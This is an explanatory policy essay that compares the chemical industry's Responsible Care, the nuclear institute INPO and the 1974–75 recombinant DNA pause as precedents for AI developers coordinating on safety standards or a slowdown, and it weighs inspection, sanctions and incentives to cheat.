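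World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that the industry's collective insurer considers an operator's rating when it sets premiums, so a careless operator can pay more every year even if it never has an accident. During its first 15 years, INPO also persuaded some companies to shut down plants or delay opening them until they had fixed specific safety problems.

If persuasion fails, INPO can turn to the government. King and Lenox report that INPO twice chose to show the NRC its assessment of a plant, which the NRC could then inspect, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". No government agency backed Responsible Care's codes in this way, although chemical companies also had to obey pollution and safety laws.

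Rees judged INPO a great success, but it is hard to measure how much of the improvement in nuclear safety it caused. Every American operator belongs, so nobody can compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did for chemicals. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Hausman found that reactors became safer after they were sold to independent companies, but we can't use this to separate INPO's effect from the NRC's, because both supervised the reactors that were sold and those that weren't.

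INPO's members were also unusual competitors because, when they founded it, most sold electricity in their own areas at prices set by regulators. They therefore lost little by sharing what they knew. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission suggested a similar institute for oil companies. Oil & Gas Journal found the idea intriguing but warned that oil companies would worry more about competition law and exposing trade secrets. Hausman's result is somewhat reassuring here, but INPO had been inspecting plants for about two decades by the time many reactors began to compete in electricity markets.

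### The pause on recombinant DNA experiments

Responsible Care and INPO set standards for work that companies kept doing. The biologists who developed recombinant DNA, a technique for joining DNA from different organisms, instead agreed to stop some of their work.

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking scientists around the world to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics or an ability to make toxins that they did not naturally have. The other would put DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours, into bacteria. Nobody had been hurt, but the scientists feared that such bacteria might escape and infect people.

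The request had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows, laboratories complied. The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975, around 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to let most of the work resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. These included more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside them. The most dangerous experiments remained off limits. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into rules for the researchers it funded, who could lose their grants for breaking them.

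The biologists also competed to publish first, but very little money depended on the result. Although Stanford University applied for a patent on the technique during the pause, Genentech, the first company built around it, was not founded until 1976. A laboratory that waited seven months risked losing credit for a discovery, whereas an AI developer that waits could lose billions of dollars. The scientists and their staff also bore much of the danger themselves, because they were the most likely to catch an infection.

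The pause covered only a few experiments, which made it easier to accept. Later experience suggested that most of the work was safer than Berg and his colleagues had feared, and officials relaxed the rules. The episode is good evidence that competing researchers can stop for a few months, but not that stopping prevented a disaster.

### Five conditions for keeping an agreement

King thinks effective programmes have outside pressure on their members, impartial checks and a way of revising their rules. Judging by these three cases, it also matters how many organisations must cooperate and how much each suffers from another's failure.

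| | Chemical companies | Nuclear operators | Biologists | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 130 of about 1,500 firms belonged in 1990 | Far fewer, and all belong | Few laboratories had the technique | A handful lead, but many others can run open models |
| Shared reputation | Strong after Bhopal | Very strong | Moderate | Growing |
| Inspection | Self-grading, then outside certification | Regular visits to every plant | None during the pause | Evaluators with limited access at some companies |
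| Sanctions | Expulsion, unused by 2000 | Higher premiums and pressure from other operators | Colleagues' disapproval, then loss of grants | None in the White House accord |
| Law behind the agreement | General pollution and safety law | A regulator that can close a plant | None at first, then funding rules | Some state law and occasional federal intervention |

Because there are few leading AI developers, an agreement should be easier to reach and a breach easier to notice. But open-weight models let many more people run agents, since anyone can download one. They can also remove its safeguards without joining an agreement or accepting inspections. The nuclear operators did not have this problem, because nobody can legally run a reactor without a licence.

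AI developers increasingly share a reputation. Anthropic has warned investors that one company's incident could damage the whole industry. Unlike the early nuclear utilities, AI developers sell to the same customers, so one can hope to gain business from a rival's failure. But the shared damage can outweigh that gain. Research cited by Barnett and King found that when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more value than the company making the recall.

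Responsible Care suggests a different worry, that developers who cooperate to protect their reputation may find it cheaper to reassure people than to make their agents safer. They could invite evaluators in and publish long reports while developing models as fast as before.

Inspection will be harder than it was for INPO, because AI developers have more secrets to keep from each other. Independent evaluators can protect those secrets, but they need access and expertise that INPO gets from its members. They also need a specific requirement to check, such as a 90-day wait. If developers promised only to keep improving their safeguards, evaluators would have the same problem as Responsible Care's certifiers, who had no definite standard to check.

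Sanctions are the weakest part of any agreement the developers could make today. Competition law limits how far they can punish each other, and insurers offer too little cover for premiums to influence a large developer much. Evaluators such as METR have no equivalent of the NRC to turn to. A law like the one Amodei proposes would provide one, and a private agreement might then work somewhat like INPO. The White House accord in its present form is closer to Responsible Care.

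Even a strong American law would not bind a Chinese developer. INPO and the NRC work in one country, where the operators who fear an accident can help prevent it. American AI developers could suffer from public anger after an accident at a Chinese company they had no way to inspect. The biologists' pause crossed borders, but the biologists belonged to a scientific community that read the same journals, and their governments did not see the experiments as a contest for national power.

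### Why a limit on speed is harder to keep

The chemical and nuclear agreements did not require companies to do less business. Good safety work can even earn a nuclear operator money by preventing shutdowns. A coordinated slowdown would require AI developers to give up or delay sales, so each would gain more by cheating.

Suppose two developers agree to delay their next models by six weeks, and either could gain $1.8 billion by secretly preparing its model and releasing it on the original date. Breaking an agreement to install better barriers around agents during testing might save a developer $50 million. If inspectors catch half of all breaches, the penalty would have to exceed $3.6 billion to deter the early release, but only $100 million to deter skipping the barriers. Few private agreements could impose the larger penalty.

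INPO's record is therefore more encouraging for joint standards on testing, containment and incident reporting than for a joint limit on pace. The recombinant DNA pause is a closer precedent for a limit. It was short and covered only a few named experiments, and Berg's letter called for a conference to decide what should follow. Developers would be more likely to keep to a pause with these features, but they would have far more to gain by breaking it than the biologists did.
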